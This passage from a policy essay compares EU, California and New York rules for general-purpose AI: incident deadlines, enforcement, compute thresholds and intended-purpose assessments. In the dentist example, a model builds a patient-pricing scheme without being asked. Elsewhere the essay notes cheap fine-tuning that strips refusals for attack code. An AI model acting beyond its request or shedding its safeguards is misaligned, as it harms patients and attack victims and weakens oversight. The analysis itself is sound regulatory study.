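- two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of the model's parameters
- 10 days for a death
- 15 days for serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental rights law

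The developer then updates the report at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and files a final report within 60 days of resolving it. The time limit for the initial report starts when the developer learns, or has good reason to suspect, that its model was involved. Poor monitoring may therefore delay the initial report, although signatories to the Code also agree to check police reports, news coverage and social media.

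A failed attack is a "near miss", which has no reporting deadline of its own. But the developer may have to reassess the model and update its report after a near miss, so a series of failed attacks on hospitals should lead to a new assessment before an attack succeeds.

### Who signed, and what signing changes

The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 organisations that have signed the whole Code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI has signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta, which refused to sign in 2025, is not on the list, nor are the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Alibaba. Daws (2026) reports in *OpenAI aligns safety practices with EU AI Act's GPAI Code* that OpenAI published an account of how its work matches the Code in July 2026.

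Developers must comply with Article 55 even if they choose not to sign the Code. A developer that does not sign has to show the AI Office that its own measures are adequate, for example by comparing them with the Code's. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, it can also expect more requests for information and for access to its models. The Commission mainly checks whether signatories keep to the Code, and it takes their commitments into account when it sets a fine.

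Signing the Code does not prove that a developer complies with the Act. Under Article 55, regulators presume compliance only when a developer follows official European standards, although CSET described the Code as offering this "presumption of conformity". Until those standards exist, a developer can use the Code to demonstrate compliance, but the Commission can still disagree. A signatory may withdraw at any time.

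Under this arrangement, a developer that already does most of what the Code requires has good reasons to sign. One that does little has less incentive and might prefer to argue with the AI Office about what "adequate" means. That argument would be hard to win, though, because the Code gives officials a detailed example of what other companies manage to do.

### The Commission's powers since August 2026

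The Commission could not enforce these duties for the first year. Since 2 August 2026, it has been able to require information, evaluate models, and tell developers to mitigate a risk or to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. The European Commission's *Article 93* calls these instructions "requests", but the Commission can fine a developer that does not comply. It can order a developer to mitigate a systemic risk only if its own evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern". Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, under the European Commission's *Article 101*. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could therefore be fined up to €600 million.

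*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets out the detailed rules. Officials evaluating the programming model could demand its source code and parameters, and every kind of access that the developer's own employees have. They could also make the developer switch off any logging that would record their tests, so that the developer could not prepare the model for them. In urgent cases, the Commission can keep a model off the market before opening formal proceedings if there is an apparent breach of the Act and a risk of serious damage. Before imposing a fine, the Commission must give the developer at least 21 days to respond to its preliminary findings.

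The European Commission explains in its guidance on the start of enforcement that it prefers to begin with technical discussions and use its formal powers if those fail. The AI Office nevertheless sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, three weeks after it gained the power to do so. Mätzler, whose firm represents developers in the EU, reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that developers of models with systemic risk received additional questions about Article 55.

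In September, a spokesperson for the Commission said the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models", as Cornelißen (2026) reports in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*. The first test of the new powers concerns incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026).

The main constraint is staff. Stan (2026) reports in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that the unit that evaluates models had 36 people just before the powers took effect. The experts who led the drafting of the safety chapter had called for 100 in the AI Office's safety unit. They also recommended higher pay and faster hiring, like those at the UK's AI Security Institute, which has recruited from the leading developers even though it has no law to enforce. A later study by the think tank Pour Demain,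 cited in Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, recommended at least 160 staff to work on general-purpose models by 2030.

The AI Office has some outside help. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) describes a scientific panel of 60 experts, a secure channel for whistleblowers, and another for companies to report the developer of a model they build on. A whistleblower could tell officials that the test on 40 networks left out the hardest ten, an omission they might never discover from the model report. But someone still has to read the report, rerun the test and argue with the developer's engineers about the result. With a few dozen people and several major releases a month, the AI Office will have to choose which reports to check closely.

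### California's SB 53

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) has been in effect since 1 January 2026. It covers developers that have trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations. Most of its duties apply only to "large" developers, those that together with their affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year.

A large developer must publish a safety framework, follow it, and review it every year. If it makes a material change, it has 30 days to publish the new version and its reasons for the change. When it releases a new model, it must also publish a report that summarizes its risk assessments, their results and the role of any outside evaluators. It may redact trade secrets and details that would endanger security, but must describe what it removed and why. It must also send California's Office of Emergency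 Services regular summaries of the risks from models it uses only internally.

The public is therefore entitled to more information in California than under the EU's Code, although the AI Office receives much more than any Californian official. SB 53's main legal effect is to make developers keep the promises they chose to publish. It does not specify how to test a model, require outside evaluators or define a good safety margin.

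SB 53 also covers a narrower range of risks. It concerns "catastrophic" risks, in which a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. A cyberattack counts only if the model carries it out without meaningful human oversight. If the ransomware gang directed the model at every step, the attack would fall outside that part of the definition, regardless of the damage.

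California's rules on incident reporting have similar gaps. A developer must report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. But the theft of a model's parameters counts as a critical safety incident only if it leads to death or injury. The EU's Code requires developers to report a theft of parameters within five days, when there might still be time to prevent harm. California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation, which is little compared with the cost of training a leading model.

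### New York's RAISE Act

New York's legislature passed a stricter bill, the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, in June 2025. It would have banned developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December after the legislature's leaders agreed to amendments that brought it close to SB 53. The amended act drops the ban, reduces the maximum fines to $1 million and $3 million, and takes effect on 1 January 2027.

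New York kept a shorter deadline for reporting incidents, 72 hours after the developer determines that one has occurred. This gives officials an earlier warning, although a developer will often know little about the cause after three days. The state is also creating an office in its Department of Financial Services to oversee large developers and publish annual reports. The office could matter more than the difference in fines, because someone will have the job of reading the frameworks.

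| | EU: AI Act and Code of Practice | California: SB 53 | New York: RAISE Act, as amended |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | Duties since August 2025; enforcement since August 2026 | Since January 2026 | From January 2027 |
| Developers covered | Those whose models have systemic risk, presumed above 10^25 operations | Above 10^26 operations; most duties only above $500 million in revenue | Above 10^26 operations; main duties only above $500 million in revenue |
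| Cyberattacks covered | Help with large, sophisticated attacks, whoever directs them | Attacks by the model without meaningful human oversight, above the catastrophic threshold | Largely as in California |
| Who gets the documents | AI Office gets the full framework and model report; the public sometimes gets summaries | The public gets the framework and a report on each new model | The public gets the framework and a report on each new model |
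| Incident deadline | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours |
| Maximum fine | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| Power to withdraw a model | Yes | No | No |

A developer that sells the same model in all three places will probably do one assessment and adapt the paperwork for each. CSET also expects this, because training a separate model for Europe would cost too much. The documents Californians read could then reflect the EU's more demanding process, which SB 53 does not require.

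### How good are the frameworks?

All three regimes depend on the quality of the developers' safety frameworks. *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, December 2025) graded twelve companies' frameworks on 65 criteria from risk management in safety-critical industries. The criteria cover how a company identifies, analyses and treats risks, and how it governs that process. The scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A company that copied the best practice from every other framework would have scored 52%.

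The last figure suggests that companies could have avoided much of the weakness by using better methods that others had already written down. Fixing the rest would have required measures that none of them had adopted. Almost no company stated in numbers how much risk it would tolerate or specified the capabilities at which it would pause development.

A framework's grade is only indirect evidence about safety, because a company could follow a vague framework carefully or ignore a detailed one. The scores also date from before the Commission could enforce the Act, and companies have had reason to improve their frameworks since. But vague frameworks are still a problem under SB 53, because the attorney general can't easily show that a developer has violated one.

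The Code's requirements were well ahead of normal practice when the Commission published it. In July 2025, CSET cited a study in which fewer than half of the companies reported substantive tests for abilities that could help with biological or cyber terrorism, and even those tests seemed to lack validity.

### Who should decide how much risk is acceptable?

The developer of the programming model set its limit at 10 networks out of 40. It could have chosen 20, and a competitor might choose 5. The people an attack would harm, such as the hospitals' patients, had no part in the decision, and the developer loses money every week it delays a release. CSET raises this objection but adds that developers must at least define their limits in advance, so they cannot adjust them to suit a particular release.

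That protection is weaker than CSET suggests. The Code lets a developer update its framework, as long as the developer records how and why and keeps the framework at the state of the art. If the new model took over 12 networks, the developer could decide that its old test was too easy and replace it. The AI Office would receive the updated framework and could object, but the developer would not need its permission.

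The case for letting developers set the limits is that fixed limits would soon be outdated. The Code's introduction refers to the rapid pace of AI development, and the text mostly requires "state-of-the-art" methods without naming particular tests. The Act's threshold of 10^25 operations is a good example of the problem. In their statement on the finished chapter, the experts who led the drafting warned that the threshold might soon cover far more than the most advanced models, although it may have been appropriate when the EU passed the Act. A legal limit of 10 networks out of 40 could become obsolete even faster, because developers would design better tests and attackers would find new methods.

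This argument is convincing against writing test scores into law, but less convincing against setting any limit on harm. A regulator could limit how much any model may add to the yearly probability of an attack that closes a hospital, and leave developers to show through their tests that their models stay within that limit. Better models and tests would not make such a limit obsolete. But nobody can yet estimate the probability well, so a developer could choose assumptions that put its model just below the limit.

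As a more modest first step, the AI Office could tell the most permissive developers to justify how their limits differ from others' or adopt the stricter limit. It receives every signatory's unredacted framework, so it can see which developers set the limit at 5 networks and which at 20. The Code allows the Office to issue guidance between formal revisions, and the Commission plans to review the text at least every two years. Such a request would not settle how much risk society should accept, but it would stop the least cautious company from setting its own limit without defending it.

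## Does training compute pick out the models that need most scrutiny?

The EU, California and New York all use training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, to decide which developers get these extra duties. Nobody counts the operations one by one. Developers and researchers usually estimate them from the number of parameters (the values a model adjusts as it learns) and the number of tokens (words or parts of words) in the training data:

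training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

For each token, the model does about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition, to predict what comes next. Working out how to correct the parameters takes about four more. A model with 200 billion parameters that trains on 10 trillion tokens therefore needs

6 × (2 × 10^11) × (1 × 10^13) = 1.2 × 10^25 operations.

That is just above the 10^25 threshold at which the EU presumes systemic risk, and well below the 10^26 threshold in California's and New York's laws. The developer would have to give the AI Office a model report but would have no duties under either state law, unless it had also trained a larger model. The European Commission uses a much lower threshold, 10^23, as a guide to whether a model that generates text, speech, images or video is general-purpose.

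Many large models use only some of their parameters for each token, and for these models the formula counts only the parameters used. When the parameter or token counts are secret, researchers can estimate compute from the hardware instead. For example, 10,000 chips that can each do 10^15 operations per second, running at 40% of that speed, need about 35 days to train the example model.

The result also depends on what counts as training. Our World in Data's *Notable AI models* uses figures from the research group Epoch AI that combine the main training run and later fine-tuning. Under the AI Act's *Recital 111*, developers must also count the computation used to generate synthetic training data, so a model's legal total can be higher than its published one.

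### Why legislators chose it

Before training starts, a developer decides how large the model will be and how much data to train it on, so it can estimate the compute months before anyone can test the model. Two engineers with the same records should also calculate nearly the same amount of compute, though they could disagree at length about whether the model is dangerous.

Compute is also closely tied to cost. If an hour on one of the chips above costs $2, the example model costs about $17 million to train, and a model at 10^26 costs about $140 million. A university department or a small software firm will not cross either threshold by accident.

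California's legislature wrote similar aims into SB 53. Officials who review the law's definitions must consider whether developers can tell in advance if they are covered, how simple the test is, and whether outsiders can verify the answer (*Business and Professions Code section 22757.14*, Public.Law). Training compute is a simple test that developers can apply in advance, but it is hard for outsiders to verify. Our World in Data reports that Epoch has no compute figure for about half of the notable models in its database, including many of the newest leading ones.

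### Better methods need less compute

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, measured how quickly developers learn to do more with the same compute. They combined 1,324 results from 179 models on 38 benchmarks (standard tests) into one capability scale, then related a model's capability *C* to its training compute *F*:

C = k × ln(F) + b

Here *k* is how much extra compute improves capability, and *b* is the quality of the training methods. Models in the same family are trained with the same methods, so differences between them show the effect of compute alone. Three families of Meta's Llama models gave an average *k* of 0.168. Among the leading models, *b* rose by 0.297 a year. The compute needed for a given capability therefore fell each year by a factor of e^(0.297 ÷ 0.168), or about six.

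At that rate, developers can match an existing model with a tenth of its compute after about 15 months. The example model is so close to the EU's threshold of 10^25 operations that a competitor could match it while staying below the threshold after about five weeks.

The sixfold figure is very uncertain. One Llama family alone gives a fourfold gain and another a twentyfold gain, so the tenfold saving could take from 9 to 20 months. The full range runs from no gain to fiftyfold. Ho and colleagues distrust the family with the highest estimate. They also assume methods improve equally fast for small and large models, an assumption they had too little data to test.

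Anthropic has since provided more direct evidence. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), by the company's chief science officer, reports that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, were trained with less than 10^26 operations. It adds that public estimates have typically been too high. The operation count includes the later stages of training, according to a social media clarification reported in *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong.

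These models are not "frontier models" under SB 53, so the law does not require Anthropic to publish a report when it releases them. Anthropic publishes such reports anyway, but a less open developer with an equally capable model could lawfully publish nothing.

This is a serious problem for California's 10^26 threshold but probably not yet for the EU's 10^25 threshold. Vladimir Nesov, who replied to backslashN, had estimated that Anthropic trained some of its Opus models with about 3 × 10^26 operations. Nesov now guesses 450 billion active parameters and 60 tokens per parameter, which implies about 7 × 10^25 operations, below California's threshold but seven times the EU's. Nesov also points out that Anthropic's statement covers only "most" models, so its largest ones may well have used more than 10^26 operations.

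### A fixed line also catches too much

Developers are also using more compute as methods improve. The compute behind notable models has grown about 4.3-fold a year since 2010, according to Our World in Data, and the highest estimate, for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, is 9.4 × 10^26 floating-point operations, 94 times the EU's threshold. Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) warns that more and more models could cross even SB 53's higher threshold.

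The investor David Sacks made this objection to a draft federal bill that uses a threshold of 10^25 and that he attributes to Anthropic. In a post quoted in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026), he argued that the bill would eventually "sweep in most of Silicon Valley". The experts who led drafting of the EU's safety chapter had a similar worry about the Act's threshold.

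Whether the compute threshold is now too high or too low depends on its purpose. The AI Act defines high-impact capabilities relative to the most advanced models, so a model that led the field in 2024 can drop out of scope once others overtake it, and the threshold should rise as the frontier advances. But a model that can help someone attack a hospital can still do so after a better model comes out. A regulator concerned with that ability should lower the threshold as methods improve, even though this would bring in many more developers, most of them smaller.

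Lowering the compute threshold would be easier to justify if models just above it carried only light duties. A start-up could reasonably report its compute and a few test results, but it might not be able to afford everything the EU's Code requires of OpenAI.

### Compute that the total leaves out

A model can also become more capable without further training. Reasoning models write long intermediate steps before they answer, and each token takes about two operations per parameter. The example model would use about 2 × 10^14 operations for a 500-token answer, and about a hundred times as many if it first wrote 50,000 tokens of reasoning. Its training compute would be the same in both cases, because the EU counts only computation done before deployment.

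Every model that advanced the frontier after October 2024 in Ho and colleagues' data was a reasoning model. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that the best score on its capability index has grown almost twice as fast since April 2024, roughly when these models appeared. Developers also increased reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for succeeding at practice tasks and does count as training compute, so it's hard to say how much of the speed-up came from longer answers.

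Developers can also save compute by training one model on another's outputs, which is called distillation. Suppose the example model writes 2 trillion tokens of text and a student model with 20 billion parameters learns from them. Writing the text takes about 8 × 10^23 operations, and training the student takes 2.4 × 10^23. Recital 111 requires counting both, but the total is still only about a tenth of the EU's threshold. The recital does not clearly include the 1.2 × 10^25 operations used to train the example model.

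The student will usually be weaker than its teacher, so it may not need the same scrutiny. But it could keep much of the teacher's skill in one dangerous field, and a different company may have trained it without the teacher's safeguards. The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 covered distilled copies of frontier models if the compute cost more than $5 million. Ho and colleagues left distilled models out of their efficiency estimate because the extra source of compute would have distorted it.

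### When a modified model gets a new developer

The EU also uses compute to decide who is responsible for a modified model. Under the Commission's July 2025 guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's general-purpose model normally becomes the developer of the new version if the modification uses more than a third as much compute as the original training. For the example model, the cutoff is 4 × 10^24 operations. If the company cannot find out the original figure, it uses a third of the relevant threshold instead, which is about 3.3 × 10^24 operations for a model with systemic risk.

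This protects the many businesses that make small changes to existing models. A bank that trains a model on its own loan documents shouldn't have to write a safety framework covering cyberattacks.

However, a modification that takes little compute can still be dangerous. Retraining the example model on 100 million tokens so that it stops refusing requests for attack code would take about 1.2 × 10^20 operations, less than a thirty-thousandth of the amount that would make the company a developer. The original developer has to consider such changes when it releases a model's parameters, but it can't supervise everyone who downloads them. The Commission could close much of this gap with a separate test for modifications that remove safeguards, however much compute they use.

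### Correcting the first filter

Mistakes at the threshold matter less if someone corrects them afterwards. Under Recital 111, the EU's threshold is an initial one, which the Commission should adjust as algorithms and hardware improve and supplement with capability benchmarks. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk if its capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of models above it. The criteria include the quality and size of the training data, the number of users, the model's autonomy, and the tools it can use.

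Under the Act's annex, having 10,000 registered business users in the EU only creates a presumption that a model has a high impact on the market, and the Commission then weighs that presumption with the other criteria. This has caused some confusion. *AI Regulation Draws Fire From EU AI Act Rules* (Mills, 2026) describes 10,000 registered business users as a trigger for the duties, alongside 10^25 operations.

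Designation could bring in an efficient model that the compute threshold misses, but probably too late to provide early warning, which is the main advantage of using compute. A developer below the threshold does not have to notify anyone, so officials may first hear of the model when it is released. A small staff, already busy with the models above the threshold, then has to gather evidence and give reasons for the designation.

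California's officials cannot designate individual models. Instead, the State of California's *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code* requires the state's Department of Technology to recommend changes to the definitions every year, starting by 1 January 2027. The legislature then has to pass them. If that takes a year, the compute needed for a given capability will fall by another factor of six in the meantime, by the central estimate.

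### Capability, money and users

A capability test would measure more directly what legislators care about. Two models that can each take over 8 of 40 simulated company networks get the same result, regardless of how much compute went into them. But nobody can run the test before the model exists, and the score depends on the testers' skill and on how long they let the model reason. A general score can also hide a model's unusual strength in one area. Ho and colleagues found that Claude models did better on a coding benchmark than their overall capability predicted, and worse on one that involves images.

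OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed limits on pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. Developers would agree on the limits and not cross one until they could understand and monitor their models well enough. This deals with the efficiency problem, because a developer that reaches the same loss with less compute reaches the same limit. Developers can also forecast loss. But as Kaplan notes, pretraining loss does not reflect reinforcement learning, the stage in which models learn much of their skill at coding and science. A developer could therefore stay within a loss limit and still make its model far better at writing attack code.

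Money is easier to check than either. SB 53 combines its compute threshold with the $500 million revenue test, which exempts small companies but also any well-funded laboratory that has nothing to sell yet. A Michigan bill uses spending instead. Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow* explains that the bill would cover any company that spent at least $100 million in the past year and at least $5 million on a single model. At the chip prices above, $5 million buys about 3.6 × 10^24 operations, so the bill would reach efficient models that both compute thresholds miss. The foundation objects that compliance gets harder when every state has its own definition. That is a good reason for states to agree on one test, but not a reason to base that test on compute.

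The number of users is a good measure for harms that grow with reach, such as manipulation or biased answers. It is a bad measure for weapons, where a single capable user may be enough, and for any model that has not been released, since it has no users yet.

Of these tests, spending seems the best one to combine with compute. It is known early, and auditors already know how to check it. A developer that finds a more efficient method also usually spends the savings on more research, so its total budget stays above the threshold even when the cost of each model falls below it. A spending test would still miss a cheap distilled model from a small company, which a regulator could find only by testing the model itself.

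## How can a system without a fixed purpose be assessed?

Compute and spending tests determine which developers must examine a model as a whole. They don't help a town council decide whether it can use a chatbot to rank job applicants. The council must turn to the rules for high-risk uses, which depend on an intended purpose that the chatbot's developer may never have stated.

### What the intended purpose settles

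Under the AI Act, a system's intended purpose is the use its developer has in mind, including the context and conditions, as the developer describes it in the instructions, the sales material and the technical documentation. For the bank's loan model, one sentence would do: the model estimates how likely an applicant for a consumer loan is to default. An assessor needs that sentence to work out:

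- the risk class, which is high because Annex III lists credit scoring
- the people affected, who are loan applicants and above all those the bank refuses
- the test data, which are old loans with known outcomes, since Article 9 requires metrics and thresholds that suit the purpose
- the foreseeable misuse, which the Act defines as use outside the intended purpose, such as a landlord's use of the model to screen tenants

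Boine and Rolnick (2023), in *General Purpose AI Systems in the AI Act*, trace the idea of assessing a product by its intended use to product law. A manufacturer of geotextiles, permeable fabrics that drain or reinforce ground, follows one European standard when it sells the fabric for roads and another for dams. A French court cancelled the sale of a pony that was two centimetres taller than advertised. The buyer wanted it for competitions with a height limit, but the extra height would not have mattered to most other buyers.

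### When the system comes before its purpose

Writing while the EU was still negotiating the Act, Boine and Rolnick argue that its rules for high-risk systems only make sense if a developer chooses a purpose and then builds a system for it. The developer of a general-purpose model builds the model first, and its customers choose the purposes later. To comply, the developer would have to pick training data that represent the people its customers will assess, and reach an accuracy that suits the customers' decisions, before knowing who those people are or what the decisions will be. It can't meet the requirements for every possible use as a precaution, because there are too many uses and their requirements differ.

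The developer may not know what its model can do. GPT-4 learned the basics of chess although OpenAI had not set out to teach it. Researchers also got a language model to reproduce the predictions of COMPAS, a program that estimates whether a defendant will reoffend. Making such estimates is a high-risk use under Annex III.

A customer, such as a city, that used a general-purpose model in a listed high-risk field would have to find out whether the training data represented its residents, write technical documentation for a system it did not build, and in most cases retrain the model. Boine and Rolnick expect customers to ignore the rules, avoid these models in high-risk fields, or do the work. They think schools, courts and emergency services are unlikely to do the work.

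The Council of the EU, which represents the member states, changed its approach twice. In November 2021, it proposed that general-purpose systems have no intended purpose and so trigger no duties, but that anyone who used one in a high-risk setting would count as its developer. In May 2022, it instead put most of the high-risk duties on the original developers, unless their instructions explicitly excluded high-risk uses. In November 2022, it kept some duties but left the details to future legislation, five days before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The first approach survives in some form in Article 25 of the Act, and the second in the Commission's draft guidelines.

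Boine and Rolnick overstate the difficulty when they call compliance impossible. A council can test a chatbot on job applications it decided last year without seeing the training data, much as US agencies must under OMB memo M-25-21 when they rent a model. Today's models are also more likely than those of 2023 to do a narrow task well without retraining. But the council can't show that the training data suited its applicants, because only the developer has that information.

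Their other objection, which holds regardless of the order of events, is that a list of high-risk uses covers harms that come from the setting in which a system is used, such as an unfair refusal. But a general-purpose system can do harm in almost any setting. No sensible list would include answering a question about someone, yet ChatGPT invented an accusation that an American radio host had embezzled money from a non-profit organisation.

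### Regulating models by what they can do

The Act eventually came to regulate AI systems by the risks they pose and general-purpose models by their capabilities, as European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025) summarises it. Some legal critics argue that the rules for models don't belong in a risk-based law at all. The likelihood and severity of a harm depend on who uses a model, for what and on whom. Training compute doesn't measure these factors, and effects on the EU market or on society as a whole are hard to express as probabilities. A developer could therefore face strict duties for a large model even if its customers use it mainly for proofreading. The critics also object that the Act does not clearly let developers weigh a system's benefits against its risks, as EU law on medical devices does.

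They are right about how the Act selects models but less convincing about what happens after that, because the Code of Practice makes developers write scenarios, which supply the missing context. A ransomware gang that attacks hospitals is a user with a purpose, though not one the developer intended. The developer can at least try to estimate how likely and how serious such an attack would be.

This works for a few extreme dangers. A developer cannot write a scenario for every council, school and clinic that might use its chatbot, and the Code doesn't require it to. So someone else, usually the organisation that chooses the ordinary uses, has to assess them.

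### The dentist's problem

That organisation may not yet know how it will use the system. In Hyperdimensional's *Impact Assessments are the Wrong Way to Regulate Frontier AI*, the policy writer Dean Ball accepts that an assessment can make sense for a bank's loan model, because introducing the model is already a large project and the bank's old data may reflect past discrimination. Ball then imagines a dentist in a state with a law like the one Colorado passed in 2024.

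The dentist asks a new model for help with invoices and forms, and gives it a few sample patient records. It fills in the forms within seconds, then designs a system that would cut the office's time on paperwork by 80%. Without being asked, it also builds a statistical model of patients' future dental needs, with a pricing scheme that could raise revenue by 11 to 14%.

Because the new prices could affect some groups of patients more than others, the dentist probably has to write an impact assessment, which must state the purpose, intended uses and context. The dentist must describe the use before starting, but can only find out what the model is good for by using it. Each change of plan then requires an update. Ball expects larger firms to respond by centralising decisions about AI, monitoring employees' use of it, and keeping to an outdated plan to avoid new paperwork. Ball would exempt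 general-purpose generative models completely.

A reader of Hyperdimensional replied that it would be irresponsible to change a business this much without understanding how the system works or whether it is trustworthy. That is a good answer about the prices, since patients would pay more because of a calculation nobody had checked. It is a weaker answer about the invoices, because the dentist can correct a wrong one and people learn to use most office software partly by trying it.

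The dentist in Ball's story could also break the circle by running the pricing scheme on last year's records, comparing its prices with the ones patients actually paid, and writing the assessment before charging anyone a new price. M-25-21's exception for limited pilots similarly lets federal agencies test a system before assessing it. Colorado's law, since repealed, also exempted most businesses with fewer than 50 employees from writing an assessment if they kept to the uses the developer had disclosed and did not train the system on their own data. A small practice would probably not have needed an assessment to use the system for invoices, but it could have lost the exemption by building a pricing model from its patients' records.

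That pricing model is a narrow statistical system with one purpose, like the bank's, so Ball's reasoning supports assessing it. But under Ball's exemption, the dentist could ask the chatbot to set each patient's price instead, without having to do an assessment. Exempting routine uses, such as invoicing, would be better than exempting a whole type of model.

Ball makes a stronger point in asking how a non-expert can assess an expert's work. The model's proposal draws on economics, statistics and law. The dentist will not learn enough about these subjects from writing an assessment to find a mistake in the proposal, so some of the knowledge has to come from the companies that made the system.

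### Who knows the model and who knows the use

Those companies often know little about one another. *Understanding accountability in algorithmic supply chains* (Cobbe, Veale and Singh, 2023) describes an "accountability horizon", a limit on how far along the chain any participant can see. A council may know the company that sells it recruitment software but not the developer whose model runs inside the software, and that developer may never have heard of the council. Jotwell, a site that covers legal scholarship, points out in its review of the paper that most proposed rules assume somebody can control a system's inputs, structure or outputs. But often nobody controls enough of the system to answer for the result.

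*Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) gives three reasons why the organisation using a system may not learn of a risk. A supplier may keep what it knows confidential, or may not realise that it has created a risk. The risk may also arise only when different suppliers' technologies interact.

The last of these is the hardest to fix with better documents. Suppose a recruitment company's software shortens every CV to 200 words before passing it to the chatbot, and the council instructs the chatbot to favour continuous employment. The software tends to cut the line that explains a gap as maternity leave, so the chatbot ranks women lower. The recruitment company tested its summaries and found them accurate. The council's instruction might have done less harm if the chatbot had received full CVs. The company and the council could each assess their own part honestly and still miss the problem.

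*Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* recommends dividing responsibility according to what each participant contributed, knew, controlled and could have prevented. This is fairer than blaming only the council, but establishing those facts may be difficult even for a regulator. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026) finds that researchers have documented relatively little about which organisations supply which others.

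Article 53 of the Act covers part of the chain by letting the recruitment company ask for the model's documentation. A council that subscribes to a finished chatbot has no such right under that article because it does not build anything.

### When a deployer becomes the developer

Article 25 of the Act transfers the developer's duties to another organisation in three situations, which the European Commission summarises in its draft guidelines of May 2026. The organisation takes on the duties if it:

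- puts its own name or trademark on a high-risk system that is already on the market
- substantially modifies a high-risk system, which remains high-risk
- changes the intended purpose of a system that was not high-risk, including a general-purpose one, so that it becomes high-risk

Changing a system's purpose matters most for chatbots, because an organisation can do it without retraining anything. If a developer sells a chatbot for office work and a council sets it up to rank applicants, the council takes over the risk management process, the technical documentation and the conformity assessment. It is reasonable to make the council responsible for a choice the developer did not make, but this gives the duties to the party that knows less about how the system works.

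Article 25 is meant to compensate for this by requiring the original developer to cooperate with the new one and provide the necessary information and technical access. The requirement does not apply if the original developer clearly specified that customers must not turn its system into a high-risk one. A council that ignores this restriction is at fault for losing that help, but its applicants could also suffer through no fault of their own.

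It is also unclear how small a change in use counts as a change of purpose. An HR officer might paste 80 CVs into the office chatbot one afternoon and ask for the best ten. That could count as a change of purpose, which would make the council a developer, or as misuse by an employee, in which case the council might not become one. In May the Commission was still preparing separate guidelines on Article 25.

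### Excluding high-risk uses in the terms

Developers therefore have a strong reason to write "not for use in hiring" in their terms of service. Boine and Rolnick expected this when they criticised the Council's 2022 draft. The European Commission's draft guidelines would make such exclusions harder to rely on. If a developer presents a system as broadly useful and doesn't consistently exclude high-risk uses, those uses would count as part of the intended purpose, especially where they are feasible and reasonably foreseeable. An exclusion in the terms is not enough if the developer's examples or advertising promote the excluded use.

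A developer's terms might forbid using its chatbot for hiring decisions while its website shows a recruiter sorting CVs with it. Under the draft, that chatbot is high-risk. DLA Piper (2026) reads the draft as a presumption against broadly marketed systems. This presumption "may set a high bar", because many developers advertise their products for recruitment, legal research and government decisions.

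This closes an obvious loophole, but the developer can create another by deleting the recruiter from its website and repeating the ban in every document. The chatbot would still rank CVs just as well, and the draft does not require the developer to make it refuse. Few developers will instead assess one chatbot for every listed use it could serve. If they consistently exclude those uses, Article 25 passes the duties to the customer. The exclusion can also remove the customer's right to the developer's help, so the guidelines could leave the council worse off than before.

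A more useful response would be to sell a separate version for recruitment, with a stated purpose, tests on real job applications and instructions for the employer. Developers or recruitment companies might well do this for large markets such as hiring. But the general version will probably be cheaper and already on employees' computers.

The legal basis is also open to challenge, because the Act separates the intended purpose from reasonably foreseeable misuse, while the draft guidelines use what is foreseeable to decide what the developer intended. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle the question. According to the newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded (2026), the Commission planned to adopt the final version by the end of 2026.

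### One chatbot at a town council

A town council buys one chatbot and uses it to draft letters, rank job applicants and answer residents' questions about benefits. If the underlying model poses systemic risk, its developer has already sent the AI Office a model report, which covers dangers such as cyberattacks. The rest depends on the use:

| Use | What the council owes | What the chatbot's developer owes |
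|---|---|---|
| Drafting letters | Usually nothing; a GDPR assessment if the letters involve high-risk use of personal data | No assessment of this use |
| Ranking job applicants | A GDPR assessment now and an Article 27 assessment from December 2027; the developer's duties too, if the council changed the purpose | Risk management and a conformity assessment from December 2027, unless it consistently excluded hiring |
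| Answering questions about benefits | Probably a GDPR assessment; an Article 27 assessment if the chatbot evaluates a resident's eligibility | A notice to residents that they are dealing with AI; the same duties as for hiring if the chatbot evaluates eligibility and the developer did not exclude this |

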